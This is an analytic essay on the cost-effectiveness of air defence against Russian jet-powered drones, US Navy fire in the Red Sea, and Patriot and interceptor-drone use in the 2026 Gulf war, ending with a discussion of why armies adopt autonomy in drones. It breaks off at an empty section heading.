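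Russia's total drone launches fell from nearly 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July as it switched to jets. Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, attributed the fall to jets being more expensive and complex, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Stockpiling may also explain part of the fall, since HUR believed in August that Russia was holding back about 6,200 Gerans of all types.

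The price of jet drones does not seem to have discouraged Russia. Zelenskyy said in September that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At $100,000 each, that would buy 120,000 jets, or 10,000 a month. Continuing at 3,000 a month would cost only $3.6 billion. Russia therefore either plans a large expansion, expects to spend most of the money on loitering munitions, or pays far more than $100,000 per jet.

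### What fighters cost Ukraine

Drapatyi said F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones. If he meant 40 percent of launches, F-16s would account for half of all kills. The calculations here assume he meant 40 percent of kills, the lower figure.

Fighters carry two types of American air-to-air missile, the AIM-9 and the AIM-120. The AIM-120, which NASAMS also fires from the ground, costs about $1 million. Pilots sometimes use their cannon instead, which is much cheaper but requires flying close to a drone carrying explosives. Zelenskyy has called the use of missiles expensive but justified.

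The next table shows Ukraine's average cost per kill divided by the price of the jet-powered drone, for three possible costs of an F-16 kill. The other 60 percent of kills have an assumed cost of $10,000 each, the price of an interception by drone. This assumption favors Ukraine, because Mirages, MiG-29s and shoulder-fired missiles made some of those kills.

| Average cost of an F-16 kill | Ukraine's average cost per kill | Ratio, $70,000 jet | Ratio, $100,000 jet | Ratio, $150,000 jet |
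|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $46,000 | 0.66 to 1 | 0.46 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 |
| $500,000 | $206,000 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| $1 million | $406,000 | 5.8 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

If a jet-powered drone costs $100,000, Ukraine spends more than the drones it destroys are worth once the average F-16 kill costs over $235,000. Its interceptor drones kept the cost-exchange ratio near 0.5 to 1 against propeller-driven Shaheds, even with crew costs included. The volunteer Serhii Sternenko's charity says shooting down one jet-powered drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*).

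Individual shots can still make sense. Under the firing rule, a $1 million missile with a 90 percent chance of a kill is worth using when the expected damage exceeds $1.1 million. The expected damage from a 90-kilogram warhead heading for a power station in winter is well above that.

Missile supply is the harder limit. If Russia launches 3,000 jets a month and Ukraine stops 80 percent, F-16s would have to destroy 960. Even with only one missile for every two kills, pilots would need 480 missiles a month, and Drapatyi acknowledged that Ukraine has trouble getting enough. At $1 million per kill, 960 kills a month would cost $11.5 billion a year, almost as much as Russia's entire reported plan for 2027.

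### Faster interceptors

Ukraine's cheapest answer to jet-powered drones is an interceptor drone that can reach them. An engineer on one such programme told the Kyiv Independent that the new prototypes cost little more than existing models, such as the $2,300 Sting. The engineer has an interest in saying so, but the interceptors would still be economical at a much higher price. A $5,000 interceptor that hits one time in four costs $20,000 per kill, a ratio of 0.2 to 1 against a $100,000 jet-powered drone. At one hit in 20, the cost per kill would equal the price of the drone.

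Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* reports that a state grant programme offered 12 projects up to €150,000 each for interceptors that reach at least 450 km/h. An interceptor that flies at only 450 km/h can chase down a Geran-4 cruising at 400 km/h but not one at full speed. In August the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that jet interceptors flying at 600 km/h were in combat testing, and a turbojet interceptor called the Alexa Spatium entered service a week later. A 600 km/h interceptor that starts 10 kilometres behind a Geran-4 flying at 500 km/h would need six minutes and 60 kilometres to catch it, so even an interceptor this fast would do better to attack from the front.

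Production has been slow. At the end of August, Ukraine had only a few hundred interceptors that could stop the newest Gerans and needed thousands, an official told The Wall Street Journal, according to Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). By late October, some of the new models had shot down a few dozen jet drones, according to h.ua's *Україна збиває майже 60% реактивних «Гераней» за останні три місяці* (2026). Even 99 kills would be less than 7 percent of the roughly 1,500 jet drones that Ukraine stopped in September alone, so fighters, guns and missiles probably account for most of the improvement by then.

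Ordinary interceptors sometimes destroy jet-powered drones. In May a Ukrainian air defence regiment used a Sting to destroy a Geran-4, the first confirmed kill of that model, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new jet-powered Geran-4 just met Ukraine's STING interceptor* (2026). The Sting is slower than a Geran-4 at full speed, so the crew must have intercepted it head-on or while it was flying slowly. Such kills were rare that spring. Of the 1,257 filmed interceptions of Shahed-type drones that Militarnyi counted, only ten were of jet-powered models.

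### Does automatic guidance help?

Making interceptors faster has not been enough to catch jet-powered drones. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can’t catch Russia’s jet-powered drones* that eight Ukrainian companies said last winter that their interceptors were ready for the jets, but combat showed otherwise. According to Vivdych, an official adviser said companies had demonstrated jet interceptors but had trouble with guidance, locking onto the target and scaling up production. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Reactive Drones, also expects guidance and tracking to need new technical solutions.

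These accounts show that interceptors need better guidance, but not that today's software provides it. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia eyes faster Shahed drones* gives the most quoted success rate, crediting AI-guided interceptors with stopping more than 60 percent of their targets. Those targets were mostly propeller-driven Shaheds, and officials also reported a 60 percent rate for interceptors in general, most of which pilots flew by hand. Meduza also describes the older interceptors as steering themselves in the final stage, but SkyFall's own count implies that AI assisted in only 1 to 3 percent of its kills.

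Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* describes MaXon's largely automated interceptor as part of Ukraine's response to jet-powered drones. MaXon has not published a kill rate against jets, and neither has Vyriy for ZIRKA, a $2,000 interceptor that detects, tracks and homes in on its target automatically.

Jet-powered drones may be easier for some sensors to follow. Interceptors that exceed 350 km/h often home in on the jet's engine with infrared sensors, a Ukrainian source told Janes. The signal should be strongest from behind, where the exhaust points, so slower interceptors, which must attack from the front, probably get a weaker one.

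Automation could also help before launch. Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that against drones flying at 500 to 700 km/h, a delay of several dozen seconds can make interception impossible, and that command systems will have to classify targets automatically. At 600 km/h, a drone covers 5 kilometres in 30 seconds. In the table of defended strips, launching two minutes sooner nearly quadruples the width that one crew can defend against a Geran-4 with the same interceptor.

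In the air, autonomy would help mainly by reducing the number of attempts needed. If each interceptor has a 25 percent chance of a kill, Ukraine needs six per jet drone to stop at least 80 percent of the jets. Six interceptors are affordable at $5,000 each, but a crew with 36 seconds can't fly them one after another. If software doubled the chance to 50 percent, three would be enough. If it also let one operator launch all three at once, as SkyFall hopes its planned system will, a single crew could make all three attempts in time.

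## Air defence in the Red Sea and the Gulf

Yemen's Houthi movement began launching drones and missiles towards ships in the Red Sea in October 2023, in solidarity with Hamas. At the time, American destroyers had guns, jammers and missiles that cost $2 million or more, but no interceptor drones. From December they were part of Operation Prosperity Guardian, an American-led coalition to counter attacks on merchant and naval vessels (Vergun, 2024). The Houthis announced a partial halt to their attacks in late January 2025, after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas.

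### What the US Navy fired

That month Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, gave a rare count of what his ships had fired in 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 160 shells from five-inch guns, and a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles. The SM-2 is the Navy's standard weapon against aircraft and cruise missiles. The SM-6 can also stop ballistic missiles late in their flight, while the SM-3 hits them in space. The Navy probably fired the SM-3s to defend Israel from Iranian missiles in April 2024, not at Houthi drones.

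*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), a Military.com article, gives the same figures but says the missiles and shells were used in "380 separate engagements", which is just their combined total. The closest figure to a count of targets is the Navy's statement that its ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles. The Navy did not say how many of them each weapon destroyed.

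Military.com puts an SM-2 at about $2 million and an SM-6 at about $4 million, so those 200 missiles cost roughly $560 million. Navy Times prices the SM-2 higher, at $2.4 million. In 2024 Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then head of the Navy's surface warfare division, said the service had spent $1 billion on munitions since the previous October, according to Janes. Pyle's figure probably includes weapons fired at targets in Yemen, which McLane's count leaves out. One aircraft carrier and its escorts used 770 weapons on a single deployment, TWZ reported, twice McLane's total for the whole surface fleet.

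McLane said ships were firing about two rounds per incoming missile. If that also held for drones, the 200 SM-2s and SM-6s engaged about 100 targets, at $5.6 million per target. Dividing the same bill by all 400 targets gives $1.4 million, which understates the cost of each missile engagement because aircraft, guns and jammers dealt with many of the targets.

The Houthis' costs are even less certain. A December 2023 Politico headline, cited in FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025), compared a $2 million missile with a $2,000 drone. Shahed-type drones cost far more, and the calculations here use $35,000, the price CSIS assumed for Russia's. The table shows the Navy's cost divided by the drone's price.

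| What the Navy fires | Cost | Ratio, $35,000 drone | Ratio, $2,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AIM-9X from a fighter | $447,000 | 13 to 1 | 224 to 1 |
| One SM-2 | $2 million | 57 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Two SM-2s | $4 million | 114 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| Two SM-6s | $8 million | 229 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |

These ratios apply only to drones, but many of the targets were missiles. McLane cited the destroyer USS Spruance, which shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called using missiles on cheap drones "just a terrible equation for us", but thought the cost more reasonable against the Houthis' advanced missiles.

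### Why captains fired anyway

McLane said that warship commanders were not worried about the cost of their missiles, "nor should they be". The firing rule from the first section supports this. If two SM-2s costing $4 million in total have a 95 percent chance of destroying a drone, firing them is worthwhile when the drone would otherwise do more than $4.2 million of damage on average.

Defending a destroyer easily passes that test. If the ship is worth $2 billion and the drone would either sink it or miss, firing makes sense when the drone's chance of hitting is more than about one in 475. A small warhead is more likely to damage a destroyer than sink it, so a more realistic assumption is that a hit kills six sailors and causes $100 million of damage. At an assumed $10 million per life, the loss is $160 million, and the missiles are worth firing if the chance of a hit exceeds 2.6 percent.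 Firing is harder to justify against a drone that could do $20 million of damage to a cargo ship, because the chance of a hit would have to exceed 21 percent.

Captains also had a reason not to try the cheap weapon first. Ukrainian defenders could best protect a transformer from a Shahed by sending an interceptor drone first and keeping a missile in reserve. On a destroyer, an SM-2 missile can hit targets up to 90 nautical miles away, but to use the cheaper gun a captain must let the drone come close, which leaves little time to respond if the gun misses. Pyle said crews "have to get it right every single time".

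The Navy was more worried about running out of missiles than about their cost. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* (2025) quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, saying that ships had used more air defence missiles in the Red Sea campaign than in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said in November 2024 that the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East was reducing stocks he would need against China. The United States had 13 contractors making tactical missiles in 1990 and three in 2020, so it could not quickly make more.

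Each ship is also limited by the missiles it carries, because it cannot reload its launch cells at sea. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published in April 2026, estimates that destroyers and cruisers fill 10 to 50 percent of their cells with Tomahawks, or 10 to 61 missiles, which implies roughly 100 to 120 cells per ship. If half of a destroyer's 100 cells hold Tomahawks and the rest hold one interceptor each, firing two interceptors per target would use them all after 25 targets. At that rate, the Spruance's 13 targets would have used about half its interceptors. The real limit is somewhat higher because four of the small Sea Sparrows fit in one cell.

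### Guns, helicopters and fighters

By January 2025 the Navy was using cheaper weapons against what McLane called "more modest threats". The destroyer USS O'Kane fired its five-inch gun at drones while protecting a merchant convoy. A Sea Hawk helicopter shot down a drone, probably the first Sea Hawk to do so. Ships jammed other drones, and the Navy rushed to fit Super Hornet fighters with a new load of AIM-9X missiles, which cost $447,000 each according to budget documents used by CSIS. Replacing two SM-2s with one AIM-9X cuts the missile cost per target by almost 90 percent, not counting the cost of flying the aircraft.

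It is unknown how many drones each method destroyed. Task & Purpose reported that ships used the gun on targets that were slower or too close for missiles. Even if each drone took only five shells, 160 shells would have brought down 32 drones, less than a tenth of the targets. Aircraft probably mattered more than the gun.

Using more fighters to hunt drones near ships also increased the danger of friendly fire, because crews had to tell fighters from drones more often under pressure. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet during a sustained Houthi attack. The Navy opened three investigations and had not given a cause when McLane spoke.

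The fleet did not lose a ship in those 15 months, though Clark called the cost "pretty enormous". The Navy took about 40 days to analyse the data from its first engagement in the Red Sea, but by 2025 it could do this analysis in about 48 hours. Some reviews found software problems, and specialists flew out to the ship to fix them.

### Automatic defence at close range

Warships had automatic weapons long before modern AI. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles. It searches for targets, compares their speed and heading with limits the crew has set, and can fire without a human order. It performs target selection as described in the first section, but it uses fixed rules and radar tracks and does not learn from images. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempted such human-supervised systems from its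 senior review when they defended crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle.

A Houthi attack on 30 January 2024 showed that ships can need to respond quickly. At about 11:30 p.m. Yemen time, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East. CENTCOM did not name the weapon used, but Lendon reported for CNN in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that it was the Phalanx, in its first use of the campaign, and that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

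*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km/h. The next table compares how long the Gravely would have had against a missile at that speed and against a drone flying at 185 km/h. The first row assumes a missile 5 metres above the waves and a radar antenna 15 metres up, which puts the horizon at about 25 kilometres.

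| Distance from the ship | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km, the missile comes over the horizon | 82 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 13 km (8 miles), earlier interceptions | 42 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1.6 km (1 mile), the Gravely's interception | 5 seconds | 31 seconds |

The crew would have to launch an interceptor averaging 3,000 km/h within about 24 seconds of first seeing the missile to stop it 13 kilometres away. People can do that if they are ready. At 1 mile, the missile is only five seconds from impact. The Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, so it could fire fewer than 400 in that time, and a sailor who took two seconds to decide would lose the chance to fire more than a third of them.

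A senior defence official confirmed the close call to Navy Times (2024) and denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated, but would not explain why the ship had used the Phalanx when it had longer-ranged weapons. The Gravely incident shows why automatic fire exists, but none of these accounts specifies whether the gun was in automatic mode.

A crew has half a minute to respond to a drone that is only 1 mile away, so automation is much less necessary against drones unless many arrive at once.

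### Patriots and Shaheds in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran attacked American bases and the Gulf states with the type of drone that Russia had copied. According to CSIS, Iran launched 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones in the first four days. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile launches by 90 percent.

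American forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 of their 2,330 Patriot PAC-3 missiles in the 39 days before an April ceasefire, according to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal. At $3.9 million each, those missiles cost $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion. Fighting resumed, and by the end of July between 759 and 827 missiles remained, according to a later CSIS estimate reported by Stars and Stripes (2026).

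Many commentators blamed drones for this. A commentary in Defense One (2026) called every $30,000 Shahed that drew a $4 million Patriot missile "a massive win for Iran". According to CSIS, however, the United States almost never fired Patriots or SM-6s at cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so in the early days.

The numbers fit CSIS's account better. Firing two interceptors at each of the 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days would have taken 1,000 interceptors, close to the low estimate of American use for all 39 days. Not all those missiles came within range of American batteries, and the Gulf states fired their own interceptors, but ballistic missiles alone could explain most of the American use. Firing one Patriot at each of the 2,000 drones would have used up 86 percent of the American stock in four days.

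Defenders used cheaper weapons against most drones: guns on helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft, and air-to-air missiles. The missiles included the AIM-120, which costs $1.03 million. CSIS judged that firing one was better than letting a drone through, but was not a long-term solution. Warships helped little. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, another CSIS analysis, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, reports that no warship able to fire SM-3s or SM-6s was inside the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire.

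The drones that got through did damage out of proportion to their price. On 1 March one killed six American soldiers at a logistics centre in Kuwait. The same day another reportedly destroyed a $300 million radar in Bahrain, 10,000 times the price of the drone. On 21 November an Iranian drone destroyed a Patriot battery's radar in Bahrain, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026), citing the New York Times.

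The risk of such losses can justify firing an expensive missile at a drone when a battery commander has nothing cheaper. A drone with a 10 percent chance of hitting a $300 million radar threatens an average of $30 million in damage, so a $3.9 million missile that succeeds nine times in ten saves about $23 million on average after its own cost. Firing is therefore worthwhile even if the missile costs more than 100 times as much as the drone, unless the commander expects to need it against a ballistic missile.

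That exception matters because PAC-3 missiles are scarce. The factory makes about 650 a year, and half go to other countries. AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* reported in August that roughly 1,500 had been used. Replacing them from the American half of production would take more than four and a half years. The Army has asked for 3,203 more but doesn't expect the first until May 2029. In July, Cancian and Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that commanders might have to take more risks in choosing which attacks to try to stop.

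Interception rates for the Gulf are hard to establish. In June the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the region's bloc of six monarchies, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), but he did not give the number launched. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, outsiders cannot calculate the rates themselves because Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only interceptions, while the United Arab Emirates stopped publishing interception figures on 9 March and gave only the number of weapons it detected.

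### An AI interceptor without a sensor network

The United States had a cheap interceptor drone, Merops, from Eric Schmidt's Project Eagle. The system consists of a radar, a launcher, a ground station and interceptors that cost about $15,000 each. The interceptor flies at more than 280 km/h and uses AI to keep working under jamming. Ukrainian crews had destroyed over 1,000 Shaheds with it by July, according to InternetUA (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report.

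The table compares the cost per kill of Merops with that of the weapons used in the Gulf, assuming a Shahed costs $35,000. The 90 percent success rate for missiles is an assumption. The two rates for Merops, one per mission and one per sortie, are those Ukrainian officials have given for interceptor drones in general.

| Weapon | Price | Chance of a kill | Cost per kill | Ratio, defender's cost first |
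|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | $3.9 million | 90% | $4.3 million | 124 to 1 |
| AIM-120 | $1.03 million | 90% | $1.14 million | 33 to 1 |
| AIM-9X | $447,000 | 90% | $497,000 | 14 to 1 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 60% | $25,000 | 0.71 to 1 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 24% | $62,500 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Sting | $2,500 | 24% | $10,400 | 0.30 to 1 |

Merops must succeed more than 43 percent of the time to cost less per kill than the Shahed it destroys. Even at the lower success rate, it costs one-eighteenth as much as an AIM-120.

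The price of the Merops interceptor mattered little in the Middle East. The United States rushed 13,000 of them there, but the deployment largely failed, according to an Atlantic investigation summarised in UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*. The host countries were not ready to operate them and lacked the sensors to detect and track Shaheds. American troops made their first confirmed kill with the system in July, in Kuwait, four months after it reached the region.

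The shipment would have cost about $195 million at list price, as much as 50 Patriot missiles, which was a small expense by the standards of this war, but the delay was more serious. American officers in Germany had studied Ukraine's interceptors and sent reports to other commands in December 2025 and February 2026, urging them to copy Ukraine's defences. Ukraine had also offered Washington "drone combat hubs" that combined interceptors with radars. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military had been unprepared and described its air defences over the Middle East as the most extensive in the world.

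Software on the interceptor could not make up for the missing detection network, because operators have to know that a Shahed is coming before they launch.

The US Army has still kept Merops. The Army took 142 days to make the interceptor drone a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a weapon with its own budget line, according to *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026).

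### Gulf demand for Ukrainian interceptors

Within two weeks of the first attacks, the United States and its allies were asking Ukraine for interceptors that cost about $1,000 (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). President Trump had at first turned down Ukrainian help, telling Fox News, "We know more about drones than anybody." Washington reversed course days later, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukraine had 201 drone specialists in the Middle East by 17 March and later 228, across Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

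President Zelenskyy said in March that Ukraine could produce at least 2,000 interceptors a day (Fortune, 2026). Ukraine itself was receiving about 1,500 a day in January, so large-scale exports would have competed with its own defence unless production kept growing. Ukraine's restrictions on arms exports were another obstacle. In May, Adamowski (2026), in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, expected Gulf countries to be among the first large customers.

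Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have since signed ten-year drone agreements with Ukraine. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* attributes their interest partly to the price of American weapons, the long wait for replacements, Washington's shifting policies and its controls on how buyers use the weapons. Gulf states had announced or approved more than $5 billion in air and drone defence contracts since the war began, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised by Holovne v Ukraini (2026), but Ukraine's share is not known. China is competing for the same buyers with drones that are cheaper, quicker to deliver and less restricted, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026).

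The rush also attracted sellers with little to offer. Oleksandr, who runs an anti-Shahed project for the Ukrainian charity Dignitas, told LB.ua that many manufacturers, and some companies with no background in the field, tried to enter the market after the strikes on the Emirates. Some asked his team to test interceptors that "didn't even fly properly". A Gulf ministry without combat experience would find it harder than a Ukrainian brigade to spot such sellers.

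Interceptors from SkyFall, the maker of the P1-Sun, ran into the same trouble as Merops. The United Arab Emirates beat Saudi Arabia and Qatar to exclusive rights to them in the Gulf, but by late April a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration with existing defences were delaying the first deliveries, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). Ukraine's P1-Sun course mostly takes people who can already fly FPV drones, and the Emirates had no wartime drone force from which to recruit them.

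## Jamming, speed, range or too few pilots

Analysts give four reasons for letting drones and air defences do part of their work without a human: jamming, speed, distance and a shortage of pilots. The United Arab Emirates, for example, found it easier to buy interceptor drones than to find people to fly them. Most of these problems have cheaper solutions than autonomy. Controlling a drone through a cable defeats jamming, a satellite link covers distance, and a training school supplies pilots.

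### The speed thesis

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published an essay called "On Hyperwar". They applied the existing term "hyperwar" to a new kind of conflict in which humans would be almost entirely absent from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a common military model of how decisions lead to action. Responses would become "near-instantaneous", according to the definition quoted in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. A side with a slower loop keeps responding to a situation that has already changed, so requiring a human to approve each step becomes a weakness.

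Husain went further in a 2017 C4ISRNET interview, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*. He expected AI to shrink the decision loop "to nothingness", with commanders supplying the intent and machines doing much of the fighting. He also warned that giving up human control too soon would compromise safety. In a later text, Husain and Allen added that AI would let many machines act at once. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) still predicted a collapsing decision loop but called for safer and more explainable systems.

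Speed can mean faster decisions by commanders or faster reactions to a moving target. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American software company Palantir. Annett argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* that this kind of speed will prove decisive. A headquarters that decides too slowly usually loses an opportunity, but it can also save time without AI, by adding staff or dropping a step.

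A ship's crew has about five seconds to respond to a missile 1 mile away. Extra staff would not help, because the missile's speed and distance determine how much time the crew has.

Faster information can serve both purposes. Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that uses AI to recognise aircraft by sound, typically puts a detection on commanders' digital map within 12 seconds, according to CSIS's 2025 study. In that time a propeller-driven Shahed flies about 600 metres and a Geran-4 at full speed about 1.7 kilometres.

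Critics mostly accept that AI is faster but doubt that people can still check its work. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 made this point about American targeting (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine (*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*).

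Suppose software cuts the time needed to propose a target from 60 minutes to one, while an officer still needs ten minutes to verify it. The total falls from 70 minutes to 11, and almost all further time savings must come from checking less. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that using AI at all levels of warfare makes human judgement more important, because machines cannot reliably understand the strategic situation.

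Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, used "speed" to mean the pace of adoption when he wrote that "speed wins" in a memo on military AI. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wanted commanders to measure that pace, and thought the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". An army that follows this advice may buy autonomy to keep up with rivals before it has a battlefield problem that autonomy solves.

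### The jamming, range and labour theses

Michael Horowitz, an American scholar of military technology, is quoted in War on the Rocks as saying that Ukraine has shown both the usefulness of AI-enabled weapons "and their necessity" where the enemy can easily disrupt remotely piloted ones. On this view, armies put autonomous software on drones because jamming makes the pilot's signal unreliable.

The range thesis also concerns the radio link, but it applies even without enemy jamming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, notes that distance, terrain and the curve of the Earth can cut the link. In 2025 The Fourth Law, the maker of the TFL-1, expected terminal guidance to extend the reach of fixed-wing drones by 48 to 96 kilometres, because software could take over once the drone dropped below the radio horizon.

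Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said in a recruiting appeal quoted by Aeronaut, "Our drones are waiting for pilots, not the other way around." A RUSI commentary argues that NATO members also cannot assume they will have enough people or training capacity to give every drone its own operator. It cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to 12 weeks, and notes that each update requires more training.

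A related argument is that machines should replace soldiers in danger. CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers shared this goal because Russia has far more people. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, find the same aim in official statements and research programmes around the world. They worry that wars will become more frequent if governments lose fewer soldiers.

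Saving soldiers does not require autonomy, though. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. But the attack needed many operators, so it could have made a pilot shortage worse.

### The seven cases compared

The table lists the main pressure in each case and what autonomy contributed. The "cheapest rival" is the least expensive alternative that dealt with much of the same problem.

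| Case | Main pressure | What autonomy added | Cheapest rival | Effect on cost exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | Jamming near the target | Nothing, as a pilot steers throughout | Mortars, for targets they can hit | Jamming raises the cost per hit |
| FPV drones with terminal guidance | Jamming near the target, unskilled pilots | Steering over the last few hundred metres | A skilled pilot or a short cable | Large saving for weak crews, little for the best |
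| Fibre-optic drones | Jamming along the route | Nothing | Terminal guidance, if the pilot can get close enough to lock on | Favourable in heavy jamming, less so since fibre prices rose |
| Mid-range strike drones | Distance, links that drop in the dive | Navigation, marking targets, steering the dive | A satellite link and a pilot | Favourable against trucks even at modest hit rates |
| Defence against propeller-driven Shaheds | Many cheap targets, scarce missiles | Help with a small share of interceptions | Interceptor drones flown by hand | Large gain for Ukraine, mostly without AI |
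| Defence against jet-powered drones | Reaction time | No proven gain so far | Earlier radar warning | Poor for Ukraine when fighters use missiles |
| Ship and base defence in the Red Sea and Gulf | Reaction time against missiles, scarce interceptors | Automatic fire at very close range | Guns, helicopters and fighters, against drones | High cost per kill, but small beside the loss of a ship |

Interceptor drones produced the biggest saving in the table, and human pilots flew almost all of them by hand. The Phalanx, which has the most autonomy in choosing targets of any fielded system, protects ships so valuable that its effect on the cost-exchange ratio hardly matters.

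### What cables and satellite links show

Terminal guidance is spreading for several reasons, so its popularity is weak evidence for the importance of any one of them. The use of remedies that solve only some of the problems is better evidence.

| Remedy | Jamming | Distance | Too few pilots | Too little time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Solves it | Works at short range | No help | No help |
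| Satellite link | Resists it | Solves it | No help | No help |
| More pilots | Little help | No help | Solves it | Little help |
| Terminal guidance | Helps near the target | Helps when the link fades | Cuts attempts and skill needed | Avoids signal delay |
| One pilot for several drones | No help | No help | Helps | Allows more attempts at once |

Fibre-optic drones spread where jamming was heavy and distances were short, first along the single Ukrainian supply road into Kursk. Each one occupies a pilot from launch to impact, so an army mainly short of pilots would have had little reason to buy hundreds of thousands of them. The purchases do not show that soldiers prefer cables to software, because fibre was cheap at the time and many units found terminal guidance software immature.

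Software became more important where cables could not reach. But Ukraine also flies mid-range drones such as the Zozulia by satellite without AI, so distance alone explains the need for a satellite link but not for AI. The Hornet's software helps most when that link drops, which often happens in the last seconds of a dive.

Russia's loss of Starlink in February 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment. The distances, targets and number of Russian pilots did not suddenly change, but crews had to fall back on machine vision, according to Kirill Mikhailov. This supports the idea that armies turn to software when a link fails, though there is no published data on how the hit rate changed.

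The tasks that armies automate also suggest that saving pilots' labour is not the main aim. An FPV flight often takes 20 minutes, and terminal guidance takes over for roughly the last 18 seconds, or 1.5 percent of the flight. A designer trying to save labour would start with the rest of the flight. But steering towards a target already on screen is easier than finding one, so part of the explanation may be technical.

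Ukraine's Lyutyi, a long-range drone that CSIS credits with up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, splits the flying between software and humans differently from guided FPV drones. By March 2025 it could fly parts of its route by itself, but humans mostly steered the final approach. Long-range drones must first cross a 60-kilometre-wide belt of Russian jamming along the border. Some compare their camera view with stored satellite and terrain data, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Both the Lyutyi and guided FPV drones use software where jamming is a known problem.

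### Seconds to react

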